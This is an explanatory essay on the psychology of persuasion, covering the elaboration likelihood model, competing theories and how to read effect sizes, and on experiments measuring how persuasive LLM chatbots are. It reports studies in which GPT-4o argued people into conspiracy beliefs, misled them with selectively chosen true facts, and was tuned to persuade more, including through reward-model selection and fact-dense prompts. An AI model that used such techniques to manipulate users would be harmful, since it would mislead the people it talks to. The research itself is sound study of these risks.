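# The psychology of persuasion and the persuasive power of conversational AI

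## What is persuasion, and how is its effect expressed in numbers?

Persuasion is an intentional attempt to change someone's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour through communication, without coercion. Parents, advertisers, doctors and election campaigns all use it. Aristotle wrote about how to do it well, and psychologists have run experiments on it since the 1940s, partly to learn why the same message persuades one person and not another. For most of that time, people did the persuading, either directly or through texts and films they had made. In the 2020s, chatbots became able to argue a case in fluent conversation.

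These chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that developers train on huge amounts of text to produce text. Further training, called post-training, then shapes how the model behaves, including which requests it refuses. A prompt is the text a model responds to. It includes what the user types and often instructions from the company or researcher running the chatbot, which the user does not see. A small change to a prompt can matter a good deal. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, predict whether students would pass a course and explain each prediction. They kept the facts about each student the same, and changing only the final instruction in the prompt turned a neutral explanation into a persuasive one.

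Researchers study AI persuasion partly because a chatbot can hold personal conversations with very many people without a matching rise in cost, as *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) points out. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) adds that a chatbot can adjust its approach to each reply, that a long conversation can shift someone in steps too small to notice, and that no human reviews most of these exchanges. Governments have their own reasons to study it. In experiments covered in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, short chats with an AI moved potential voters in three countries towards the candidate they liked less. *Can AI persuade us?*, written for policymakers by Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan, describes accounts linked to a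 China-based operation that used AI to write polarising posts for both political sides, but also notes that chatbots can talk people out of false beliefs. DigiconAsia reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute has run a large persuasion study with Oxford University and the London School of Economics.

### What counts as persuasion

*What is Persuasion?* (Worthington, 2021) lists five features that the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe finds in cases nearly everyone would call persuasion: the persuader succeeds, intends to succeed, and works through communication, while the other person has some freedom to refuse and ends up in a different state of mind. Experimenters drop the requirement of success because their results may show that an attempt failed. Noels and colleagues therefore count as persuasion any intentional attempt to change attitudes, beliefs or behaviour in a specified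 direction.

Persuasion differs from coercion because it leaves people free to refuse. Worthington imagines a student who threatens to evict her roommate unless the roommate lends her a textbook. The roommate hands it over, but it is debatable whether she has been persuaded. Miller and Levine make a similar point in *Persuasion*, where they say that persuasion requires "private acceptance", which a threat does not produce.

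Intent separates persuasion from mere information. A railway timetable changes what people believe about the next train, but its publisher isn't trying to persuade them. With a chatbot, it is less obvious whose intent should count. In most experiments it is the researchers', since they write the prompt. El-Sayed and colleagues avoid this question by leaving intent out of their definition for AI, which counts an output as persuasive if it is likely to convince users to shape, reinforce or change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences.

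Manipulation is much harder to define, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reports no agreed definition. Some philosophers define it as influence that bypasses reason, as subliminal advertising would if it worked. Others define it as trickery, which means getting someone to adopt a false belief or an unfitting emotion. A third group defines it as pressure, such as nagging or emotional blackmail. Each account misses something. The trickery account, for example, doesn't cover a teenager who nags openly without deceiving anyone.

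El-Sayed and colleagues use "persuasion" as an umbrella term for rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts and sound reasons, and manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to damage a person's decision-making. This usage suits the psychology of persuasion because an experiment can measure how much a message persuaded people without settling whether the means were fair. El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the two are hard to separate in practice, since a fitness coach may cite good medical evidence and shame a client about their body in the same session.

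Suppose a chatbot makes only true claims, but picks only those that favour one side. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. They asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and had GPT-4o argue either for or against it. In one experiment, they told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. A second AI system with internet access checked the claims and rated those supporting the conspiracies 90 out of 100 for accuracy on average, and those against them 91. Arguments for the conspiracies still raised belief in them by 4.8 points on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 11.9 points without the instruction.

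The truth rule removed more than half of the effect, though some of the drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model failed to argue for the conspiracy at all. Costello and colleagues call the remaining effect paltering, the use of true statements to mislead. An average of 90 leaves room for a few false claims, so true statements may not account for all of the remaining effect. However, *Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts* (Allen, Tohidi and colleagues, 2025) supports the same interpretation with a randomised experiment, whose result is stated in the title.

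Whether this is manipulation depends on the definition. If manipulation means pressure, it is not. It also doesn't fit well with the idea of bypassing reason, because the listener was reasoning, only from an unrepresentative sample of the facts. If manipulation means trickery, it is, at least if whoever wrote the prompt knew that the missing facts supported the opposite conclusion, and this seems the most sensible answer. A defence lawyer also selects facts, but the jury knows this and hears from the prosecution as well.

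### Belief, attitude, intention and behaviour

Suppose Anna wants her colleague Ben to cycle to work. She could try to change his beliefs, attitudes, intentions or behaviour. *The Psychology of Attitudes, Motivation, and Persuasion* (Albarracín, Sunderrajan and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard definitions of these terms. A belief is the probability a person assigns to some connection, such as the one between cycling and getting hurt. An attitude is an overall evaluation, such as Ben's view that cycling to work is a good or bad idea. An intention is a willingness to do something, and behaviour is what a person actually does.

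Attitudes and behaviour are related, but only loosely. Across the studies that Albarracín and colleagues cite, the average correlation between them is 0.52, on a measure where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Squaring it gives about 0.27, so roughly a quarter of the variation in what people do goes along with variation in their attitudes. For intentions and health behaviours such as exercise and condom use, the average correlations run from 0.44 to 0.56. Psychologists regard these correlations as fairly strong, but many people who approve of cycling still drive. The correlations also describe differences between people, so they don't show that improving one person's attitude to cycling will make that person cycle proportionally more.

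### Mechanisms and moderators

A mechanism is the process by which a message produces its effect. Anna tells Ben about a new riverside path that avoids the main road. If Ben is persuaded to cycle because he now knows of a safe route, the mechanism is learning a fact. If she had told him that everyone else in the office cycles, the mechanism might have been a wish to fit in. A moderator is a condition or trait that makes the effect larger or smaller. Distance could be a moderator here, since news of the path may have a large effect on Ben, who lives four kilometres away, and almost none on Carla, who lives thirty.

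An old model of belief, which Albarracín and colleagues trace to the psychologists William McGuire and Robert Wyer, makes the difference exact. Let A be "there is a safe route" and C be "cycling to work would be good for me". Then

P(C) = P(A) × P(C if A) + P(not A) × P(C if not A).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anna's news raises P(A) from 0.3 to 0.8 for both colleagues. Ben would give C a probability of 0.7 with a safe route and 0.2 without one, so his P(C) rises from 0.35 to 0.60. A safe route makes little difference to Carla's estimates, which are 0.25 and 0.20, so her P(C) rises only from 0.215 to 0.24. Both learned the same fact equally well, so the first step of the mechanism worked in both of them, and distance determined how much their P(C) changed. Albarracín and colleagues note that real people do not always combine probabilities this neatly.

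Psychologists' first serious explanation of persuasion was that people learn the message. Carl Hovland, who had studied how well US Army films persuaded soldiers in the Second World War, led a research programme at Yale through the 1950s (Psych Web, *Persuasion and Attitude Change*). He and his colleagues assumed that people accept a message partly because they learn and remember it. Greenwald (1968), in *Cognitive Learning, Cognitive Response to Persuasion, and Attitude Change*, tested this by giving people six arguments for foreign aid and six against, and having some memorise only one side. They recalled about 3 of the assigned arguments and 0.3 of the others, yet their opinions did not differ according to the side they had learned. In another experiment, students ended up closer to the side for which they had invented arguments than to the side whose arguments they had only read. Greenwald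 proposed that persuasion depends on what people think while they listen, and later theories of central and peripheral routes to persuasion built on this idea. However, his memorising groups had fewer than twenty people each, so the experiment could have missed even a sizeable difference in opinion.

### Reading an effect size

In another invented case, researchers randomly assign 800 people to two equal groups. One group chats with a chatbot that argues for a new cycle lane, while the control group chats with it about something unrelated. Everyone then rates their support for the lane from 0 to 100. The average is 58 in the first group and 52 in the control group.

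The percentage-point effect is the difference, 6 points, while the percentage increase from 52 to 58 is about 11.5 per cent. The standardised effect divides the 6-point difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread around their average. If the standard deviation is 24, the standardised effect is 6 / 24 = 0.25. Researchers use it to compare studies that used different scales, and by a common rule of thumb 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

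Chance will make two random groups differ a little, so researchers add a confidence interval. With 400 people in each group, the standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is 24 × √(1/400 + 1/400), or about 1.7. Going 1.96 standard errors either way from 6 gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.7 to 9.3. If researchers repeated the whole experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. With only 100 people per group, the interval would run from −0.7 to 12.7, which includes zero, so the same 6 points would be compatible with no effect.

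Standardised effects can mislead when the sample is unusual. Costello and colleagues report that, in their first experiment, a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed by further training raised belief in the conspiracies by 13.7 points, or 1.18 standard deviations. The standardised figure is so large partly because they kept only people who started between 25 and 75 on the scale, which reduced the standard deviation to about 12. With a standard deviation of 24, the same 13.7 points would be an effect of 0.57. The figure also measures change from before the conversation to after it, without a control group that chatted about something else, so it is not directly comparable to the 6 points above.

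Averages also don't show how much the change varies from person to person. In the same experiment, arguing against the conspiracies lowered belief by 12.1 points, about as much as arguing for them raised it. Yet 16% of the people who heard the case against changed their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 8% of those who heard the case in favour.

### How much political advertising persuades

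Political advertising is a good benchmark for judging whether a few points is a lot. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) ran 59 experiments during the 2016 US presidential campaign, with 49 real advertisements and 34,000 people. Each week they randomly assigned people to watch either campaign advertisements or one for car insurance, then asked participants how favourably they saw the candidates and how they meant to vote.

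On average, an advertisement moved opinion of the candidate 0.049 points in the intended direction on a five-point scale, or about 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The standard error was 0.020, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.01 to 0.09 and narrowly excludes zero. The effect on voting intention was 0.7 percentage points, or seven people in a thousand. Its standard error was just as large, so zero falls well within the 95% interval.

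Coppock and colleagues also looked for moderators, since a small average might conceal large effects on some people. They compared Democrats with Republicans, battleground states with safe ones, and attack advertisements with promotional ones, and found little difference in the effects. They estimate that the true effects on favourability have a standard deviation of 0.07 across experiments, so even an advertisement two standard deviations more effective than average would shift favourability by only about 0.19 points on the five-point scale. The weekly estimates from single experiments varied much more, from nearly −0.5 to 0.43 (the upper figure comes from a later *Errata* note that left the conclusions unchanged). Publishing only the most extreme ones would have given a badly distorted picture.

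The benchmark is limited to the effect of one more advertisement on people who already see many, in a race between two very famous candidates. Opinions on an obscure policy may well be easier to change. It also doesn't measure the effect of a whole campaign. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) came somewhat closer to that with a field experiment on actual election results, in which the advertisements made more than 1.1 million impressions. The effect on the Democratic vote share was again small.

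## Do people change their minds by weighing arguments or by following cues?

Greenwald's proposal fits people who think about what they hear, but people often pay little attention to a message and change their minds anyway. Around 1980, the American psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the elaboration likelihood model (ELM), which covers both cases. In *Persuasion by a Single Route*, Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) credit this model and one close rival with inspiring most of the persuasion research of their time, although they reject both.

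### How the elaboration likelihood model works

Elaboration is how much a person thinks about the arguments in a message. Suppose Ben's city plans to charge drivers for entering the centre, and he picks up a leaflet that supports the charge. How much he thinks about its arguments depends on his motivation and his ability. He will be more motivated if he would have to pay, or if he enjoys thinking things through, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. His ability depends on what he already knows about traffic, how much time he has and whether anything is distracting him.

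If Ben has both motivation and ability, he compares the arguments with what he knows and forms his own thoughts about them. Petty and Cacioppo call this the central route. Strong arguments mostly prompt favourable thoughts, which move him towards supporting the charge. Weak ones prompt objections and may even move him away from it. If he lacks either motivation or ability, he takes the peripheral route and relies on cues, which are features other than the merits of the arguments. He might notice that a professor of transport wrote the leaflet, or that it lists twelve reasons, and judge the charge on that alone.

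Elaboration is a matter of degree, so most people fall between these extremes, and both arguments and cues affect them. As elaboration rises, arguments matter more and cues matter less. Petty and Cacioppo also expect attitudes formed through the central route to last longer, resist attack better and predict behaviour better. They reason that someone who thinks about arguments keeps returning to the attitude and connecting it with other beliefs, which makes it more consistent and easier to call to mind.

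Thinking more about a message makes strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less so. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* describes experiments from the 1960s and 1970s in which distraction made strong messages less persuasive by interrupting people's favourable thoughts, but could make weak messages more persuasive by interrupting their objections.

The same feature can also work in different ways. When an attractive person advertises a beauty product, their looks can serve as a cue to viewers who are hardly thinking and as an argument to viewers who are thinking hard, since the looks may be evidence that the product works. Between these extremes, looks can affect how much people think. In a 1983 experiment by Puckett and colleagues, which Kruglanski and Thompson recount, a socially attractive source made people more favourable when the arguments were strong and less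 favourable when they were weak, as one would expect if people had read more carefully.

A feature can also bias people's thinking. In an experiment reported in *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing* (1994), the source's credibility changed how favourably people thought about ambiguous arguments, even though the task was important to them. Mood and other emotions can also play several of these roles.

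### The exam experiment

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) ran the classic test of the model with 145 students at the University of Missouri, described in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*. They told the students that the university was reviewing its policies and that the psychology department was helping to rate recordings for broadcast. Each student then heard the same man argue that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject to graduate.

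The researchers varied three things, which gave eight groups of about 18 students each. They told half the students that the changes would come the following year, and the other half that they would come in ten years, too late for the exam to affect them. They attributed the recording either to the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, chaired by a Princeton professor, or to a class at a local high school. They used either strong or weak arguments. The strong ones relied on statistics, for example that exams elsewhere had reversed a decline in test scores. The weak ones relied on opinions and anecdotes, such as a friend of the author who had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job.

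Both versions contained eight arguments by design. Chaiken (1980) had earlier compared messages with two and six arguments. People highly involved in the issue responded to the number of arguments, while less involved people responded to how likable the communicator was. But people can notice that a message contains many arguments without following them, so the number can itself be a cue. To respond to an argument's quality, they have to think about it.

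The table shows each group's average attitude to the exam on a standardised scale, where higher numbers mean more favourable attitudes. Eighteen other students, who heard no message, averaged −0.18.

| Timing and arguments | Expert source | Non-expert source |
|---|---|---|
| Next year, strong arguments | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Next year, weak arguments | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| In ten years, strong arguments | 0.40 | −0.12 |
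| In ten years, weak arguments | 0.25 | −0.64 |

When the exam was due next year, strong arguments produced attitudes about 1.1 points more favourable than weak ones, averaged over the two sources. When it was ten years away, the difference was only about 0.3 points. The source mattered more when the exam was ten years away, with the expert's advantage over the high-school class increasing from about 0.1 points to 0.7.

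These results fit the model well, but the groups were small. The difference in the effect of expertise between the two conditions was barely statistically significant. If expertise mattered equally in both, chance would produce a difference at least this large in nearly 5% of experiments. Only the two groups that heard strong arguments for an exam next year had significantly more favourable attitudes than the students who heard no message. So the experiment shows that the source affected students for whom the exam was remote, but not that hearing an expert made them more favourable than hearing no message.

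Petty and colleagues also asked the students to list the arguments they remembered. Students who had heard strong arguments recalled 4.2 on average, and those who had heard weak ones recalled 3.2. Personal relevance made no significant difference to recall. Among students who had heard the same kind of message in the same condition, those who remembered more arguments did not agree more (the correlations were 0.05 and −0.09). This supports Greenwald's view that persuasion doesn't depend on remembering the arguments.

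To test whether the result for arguments holds more widely, the communication researcher Christopher Carpenter published a meta-analysis in 2015. He statistically combined 134 effects from earlier experiments that compared strong and weak arguments at different levels of elaboration. According to Simply Psychology, strong arguments had a larger advantage over weak ones when elaboration was high, as Petty and Cacioppo predicted. The pattern was weaker in studies that measured attitudes both before and after the message.

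Carpenter's result makes it unlikely that the exam experiment was a fluke. However, most of the classic evidence comes from students who received a single message about an invented or minor issue, and combining many such studies doesn't remove that limitation.

Some evidence also supports the prediction about durability. Chaiken found that opinion change persisted more when the content of the message had produced it. In *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, Kumkale and Albarracín combined studies in which people received a message with a reason to discount it, such as a source who lacked credibility. Sometimes these people were more persuaded later than they had been at first, as though the effect of the arguments had outlasted the doubt about the source. This increase was larger among people who were more able or motivated to think about the message.

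### How much thinking is enough?

Chaiken's own theory, the heuristic-systematic model, is a close rival to the ELM. Chaiken and Ledgerwood's *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing* distinguishes systematic processing, or careful thought about all the available information, from heuristic processing, or applying simple rules such as "experts know best" to easily noticed cues. The two modes sound much like the ELM's central and peripheral routes, but Chaiken adds an account of when people stop thinking.

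People prefer to save effort, but they also want a certain level of confidence in their judgements. When their confidence is below that level, they think harder until they reach it, if they are able to. Suppose Ben is 50% confident in his view of the traffic charge, and the professor's endorsement raises this to 65%. If 60% is enough for him, he will put the leaflet down. If he wants to be 80% confident because he would have to pay the charge every day, he will read the arguments.

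An experiment by Maheswaran and Chaiken supports this idea. Participants processed the message systematically when the task was important, but when it was unimportant, they did so only if the message contradicted their expectations. Chaiken would say the contradiction lowered their confidence below the level they wanted. A supporter of the ELM could reply that surprise increases motivation, but the ELM gives less reason to predict this.

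Chaiken and Ledgerwood also distinguish three motives. People may want to be accurate, to defend a view they already hold, or to make a good impression. Any of these motives can lead to either kind of processing, but people who want to defend a view choose their rules and arguments selectively. Someone may trust an expert who supports her side, then dismiss an opposing expert on the grounds that outsiders can't be trusted. People who do this usually believe they are being open-minded.

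The two models differ most clearly over what happens to cues when an issue becomes personally important. Petty and Cacioppo expect cues to lose influence as elaboration rises. Chaiken thinks cues and arguments can add to each other's effects, and that personal relevance can even make people look harder for cues. Kruglanski and Thompson cite a 1988 study by Sorrentino and colleagues in which people who prefer certainty relied more on the source's expertise when the issue was personally relevant, the reverse of the exam result. But the ELM's supporters can accommodate both findings, because the model allows expertise to serve as an argument or a bias as well as a cue.

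### One process or two?

Kruglanski and Thompson think both models are wrong to separate reasoning from arguments and reasoning from cues. In their "unimodel", arguments and cues are both kinds of evidence, and people always reason from evidence to a conclusion by applying an "if this, then that" rule. A student who believes that experts are usually right may conclude that the exam is a good idea after hearing that an expert supports it. A student who believes that higher test scores are good may conclude the same thing after hearing that the exam would raise them.

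According to Kruglanski and Thompson, arguments matter more to people who are motivated to think because researchers usually made the arguments long and complicated and the cues short and simple. In the exam experiment, a student could take in the name of the source in a moment but had to follow a whole recording to judge the arguments.

To test this, researchers can make information about the source long and difficult. Simply Psychology gives the example of an expert's CV that is several pages long. Kruglanski and Thompson argue that such information, like a complicated argument, persuades only people who are thinking hard.

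A motivated person could easily use a simple cue as well as the arguments, so difficulty alone doesn't explain why cues lose their influence when people think hard. A further explanation, which Kruglanski offers in slides for a later talk, is that people who consider everything may pass over the cues because the arguments seem more relevant. The slides describe a review of 19 experiments in which observers mostly judged the arguments more relevant than the cues. If so, the experiments compared good evidence with poorer evidence, as well as arguments with cues.

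The exam experiment also suggests that people judge a source partly by its arguments. The students rated how qualified the author was on a scale from 1 to 11. Attributing the message to the Carnegie Commission instead of the high-school class raised the average rating from 5.7 to 6.8. Using strong arguments instead of weak ones raised it from 4.9 to 7.6. The students apparently treated the arguments as better evidence of expertise than the description of the author.

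Defenders of the ELM reply that a long CV can serve as an argument for someone who examines it carefully, so Kruglanski and Thompson's findings don't contradict the model. *Dual routes or a one-way to persuasion?* concludes that the ELM can accommodate everything the unimodel explains about persuasion, and that distinguishing between two processes helps researchers understand when and how attitudes change.

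This reply protects the ELM, but if any information about a source can serve as an argument, the two theories no longer differ over sources and messages, and many experiments can't separate them. A better test would match arguments and cues for length, difficulty and relevance, then check whether their effects still differ, for instance in how long the attitude change lasts. If they don't, there is little reason to believe in two processes. Until someone settles this, it is safest to treat "central" and "peripheral" as descriptions of how a person used some information at the time. One user could treat a chatbot's long list of statistics as a set of arguments, while another could take it as a sign of expertise.

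### Is the model too flexible to test?

Petty and colleagues used a pretest to select strong arguments, which mostly prompted favourable thoughts, and weak ones, which mostly prompted objections. It is therefore unsurprising that strong arguments persuade people who think about them. In *The Effects of Structural and Grammatical Variables on Persuasion*, Areni complains that researchers have generally treated argument quality as a convenient tool, without a theory of what makes an argument good.

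The criticism is fair, but it doesn't make the main prediction circular. The pretest doesn't determine whether the advantage of strong arguments will shrink when people have less reason to think, and Carpenter's meta-analysis confirms that it shrinks. The more serious problem is practical, since someone who wants to write a persuasive message can learn from the ELM that strong arguments work on attentive readers, but not how to write a strong argument.

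Others have tried to fill this gap. Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, argue that earlier experiments confused how desirable an argument's promised consequence is (valence) with how likely the argument makes it seem (strength). "This exam will give you a slightly nicer certificate" may be very believable and still persuade nobody. When Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken, in *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, varied the two separately, texts that promised more desirable consequences were more persuasive. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) instead judges arguments by independent standards of reasoning, such as whether there are grounds to doubt a premise.

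Independent standards of argument quality are useful because people's ratings depend heavily on what they already believe. PsyPost's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* reports an experiment in which participants could tell good political arguments from bad ones, but whether they agreed with an argument affected their ratings about three times as much as its quality did. The results of a pretest to identify "strong" arguments about immigration would therefore depend a good deal on who took part.

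A more worrying objection is that the theory can explain opposite results because it lets a feature play many roles. If expertise persuades people who are thinking hard, a researcher can say that it served as an argument or biased their thoughts. If it doesn't persuade them, that also fits the theory. Simply Psychology adds that researchers seldom measure elaboration directly and often infer it from the result, treating a large effect of argument quality as proof that people were thinking.

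Researchers can address this problem by specifying which role a variable will play before they see the data. In *Style Versus Substance*, Sparks and Areni did something like this for powerful language, a style of speaking without hedges and hesitations. They set out how it could work as an argument, a cue, a bias or a distraction, and varied how long people saw the message, which changed their ability to think about it. Researchers can also ask people to list their thoughts, which gives evidence of how much they thought about the message, separate from whether their attitudes changed. These steps make the ELM testable, but many experiments leave them out.

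James Stiff raised a different objection in a 1986 meta-analysis, arguing that the ELM wrongly treats people as able to process either arguments or cues, but not both at once. Petty and three colleagues published a reply the following year. The model does allow both to affect someone at most levels of elaboration, so this form of the objection is mistaken. It holds that as elaboration rises, arguments gain influence and cues lose some of theirs. But it is easy to get Stiff's reading from the two-route summary in many textbooks, and from experiments that compare only a high-elaboration group with a low-elaboration one.

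### Testing the theory with GPT-4

Until recently, researchers struggled to make people engage more with a message without changing much else, because a human persuader who talks to each participant brings a face, a manner and varying skill. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to avoid this problem. They ran two experiments in May 2024, one with 1,862 Americans on immigration and one with 1,819 on teachers' social and political views in the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each participant's initial view, and participants with neutral views received a message arguing for one side.

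Argyle and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of four treatments or to a control group that read or chatted about board games:

- a single generic message;
- a single message customised to the person's demographic details and political views;
- a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued its case directly;
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which GPT-4 asked questions to help people find their own reasons to change their minds, and had instructions not to introduce new arguments.

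The researchers expected the effects to increase from customisation to conversation to motivational interviewing, a counselling method. Customisation should make the arguments fit the person better, and conversation should make people think more about the arguments. Motivational interviewing should also avoid provoking people into defending their views.

The treatments generally shifted attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points compared with the control group, but their effects did not rank as expected. The generic message, the customised message and the direct conversation had similar effects. Motivational interviewing was often the weakest, and on immigration it had no statistically significant effect on attitudes. The results were similar for participants' willingness to vote for a candidate who shared GPT-4's assigned position.

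Argyle and colleagues estimate that they could reliably detect differences of more than about 1.5 points between treatments. That is precise for this kind of research, but 1.5 points is still a large fraction of the total effect. If a generic message shifted attitudes by 3 points and a customised one by 4, the customised message would be a third more effective, but the experiments might well miss the difference. The results therefore make large benefits from these forms of customisation and conversation unlikely, but they don't rule out modest ones.

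The finding on customisation is the easier one to interpret, because the generic and customised messages differed little apart from the customisation. It counts against the idea that a chatbot becomes much more persuasive once it knows someone's age, religion and party. More intimate information, or information the person volunteers during a long conversation, might still help.

The result is weaker evidence against the ELM than it looks. Argyle and colleagues suggest that theories of elaboration may need to be revised or even replaced, though they also warn against reading too much into their findings. But Petty and Cacioppo predicted that more elaboration increases the difference in persuasiveness between strong and weak arguments, not that it always increases persuasion. Argyle and colleagues did not vary the strength of the arguments, and a comparison found that GPT-4's core arguments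 were similar across the treatments. This similarity helps isolate the effect of conversation but leaves the ELM's central prediction untested.

Even if GPT-4's arguments were fairly strong, as their success in changing people's minds suggests, more thinking would have made them more effective only if the additional thoughts were favourable. That is doubtful, because every message opposed the person's own view or pushed a neutral person to one side. It is also unclear whether the conversations made people think more. The survey questions that followed didn't measure this, and people who read a single message on a divisive issue may already have been thinking hard about it. Johnson and Eagly (1989), in *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion*, found that involvement affects attitude change differently depending on whether it comes from a person's values, a stake in the outcome or a concern about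 making an impression. The students in the exam experiment had a stake in the outcome, but many people's views on immigration reflect their values, and thinking harder may mainly help them find objections.

Several explanations fit the same null result, which is the flexibility that the ELM's critics complain about. A decisive version of the experiment would have GPT-4 use strong arguments with some people and weak ones with others, in both single messages and conversations, and would ask everyone to list their thoughts. It would also measure attitudes again weeks later, because the ELM predicts that thinking makes attitude change last longer. Argyle and colleagues measured attitude change only immediately afterwards.

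The weak effect of motivational interviewing suggests that the arguments themselves caused much of the persuasion, since this was the only treatment in which GPT-4 was supposed to add none. The much larger experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) also suggest this, since AI systems persuaded people most when their arguments were dense with information.

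## Why do conversations with AI systems change attitudes?

If arguments did most of the persuading in the experiments of Argyle and colleagues, a chatbot with good evidence should be able to change firmly held beliefs. Conspiracy theories are a hard test because, according to influential accounts, people believe them to meet psychological needs and so resist evidence against them. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) asked 2,190 believers to describe a theory and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, then argued against those reasons. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect remained two months later. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false.

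### Taking the evidence away

The result didn't show why people changed their minds. The evidence may have convinced them, but they may also have deferred to a machine that seemed neutral, or relaxed because it was patient and polite. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested these explanations by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. The study randomly assigned 1,290 believers to eight versions, five of which appear in the table.

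| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (0 to 100 scale) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI has instructions to inform, not to persuade | 11.6 |
| AI keeps its replies short | 13.8 |
| Researchers present the exchange as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI has instructions to avoid evidence and reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only the version without evidence was clearly less effective. A colder manner can't explain the difference, because GPT-4o rated that version's opening messages as containing as much rapport-building as the standard ones. The version that only informed contained much less rapport-building in its opening messages, yet worked as well as the standard version.

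The instruction to avoid evidence removed specific facts, sources and logical rebuttals together, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered most. The model also used stories and appeals to empathy instead. With about 130 people in most groups, the researchers could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the standard effect, so a friendly manner could still help a little.

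A second experiment, using the newer GPT-5.2, tested whether the effect requires a back-and-forth conversation. A full conversation reduced belief in the person's theory by 14.6 points, and a single message tailored to that theory reduced it by 11.8. The back-and-forth may add something, but most of the effect doesn't depend on it. In the active control group, which chatted with the AI about an unrelated topic such as cats and dogs, belief fell by only 1.4 points.

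Across three experiments, people who trusted AI more were also persuaded more, by about 2 points for each extra point on a seven-point trust scale. People whose trust was one standard deviation below average still changed their belief by 10.7 points. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports no sign that describing the AI as a human expert weakened its effect, so people weren't simply deferring to a machine. Evidence also matters outside conspiracy theories. PsyPost reports that in experiments on elections, chatbots lost more than half of their persuasive power when researchers stopped them from using facts and evidence.

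### What makes one chatbot more persuasive than another?

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues looked for the features that make a chatbot more persuasive. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed politics with one of 19 models. The models argued for a total of 707 positions, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

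Larger models, as measured by the computation used to train them, were somewhat more persuasive. On average, a tenfold increase in computation was associated with an extra 1.6 points of persuasion. Post-training could matter more. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted attitudes by 11.8 points and the August 2024 version by 8.6, although the researchers believe the two differed only in their post-training. That 3.2-point difference is as large as the gain the trend for size would predict from a hundredfold increase in computation.

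The researchers also tried two kinds of post-training of their own. The first, supervised fine-tuning, trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, and made no significant difference. The second used a reward model, an AI system that predicts how much a reply will change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3 that Meta's open-source Llama models achieved without it. It made a small Llama model, which could run on a laptop, about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. At best, post-training increased persuasiveness by 51%. With commercial models the reward model added only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice between them to matter.

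*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) found almost the opposite in a study of 835 people in the US, who read texts instead of having conversations. Training a small Llama model to imitate persuasive arguments made it more persuasive by 0.30 standard deviations, while further training on pairs of better and worse arguments added only 0.03. But the model had previously learned from conspiracy websites, so it may have had more to gain from good examples. Dalmiere and colleagues also used people's preferences to retrain the model, whereas the reward model in the other study only chose among replies. And with about 167 people in each group, they could easily have missed a true gain of 0.2 standard deviations from the further training.

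How persuasive the models were also depended on their prompts. Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight prompts, each based on a different strategy. With the simplest, "Be as persuasive as you can", the models shifted attitudes by 8.3 points. A prompt to use facts and evidence raised this by 27%, to 10.6 points, the largest shift of the eight. The models did worse than with the simplest prompt when told to use moral reframing, which argues from the listener's own values, or deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic questions and shared experiences. Giving the models personal information about the listener added only 0.4 points on average.

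The researchers then measured information density by counting the fact-checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations. Strategies that produced more claims were generally more persuasive, with an average correlation of 0.77, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. The correlation is uncertain because it is based on only eight strategies at a time, and its 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99. But the pattern also held across all the combinations of model, prompt and training, where information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness. Among models with their developers' own post-training, it accounted for 75%.

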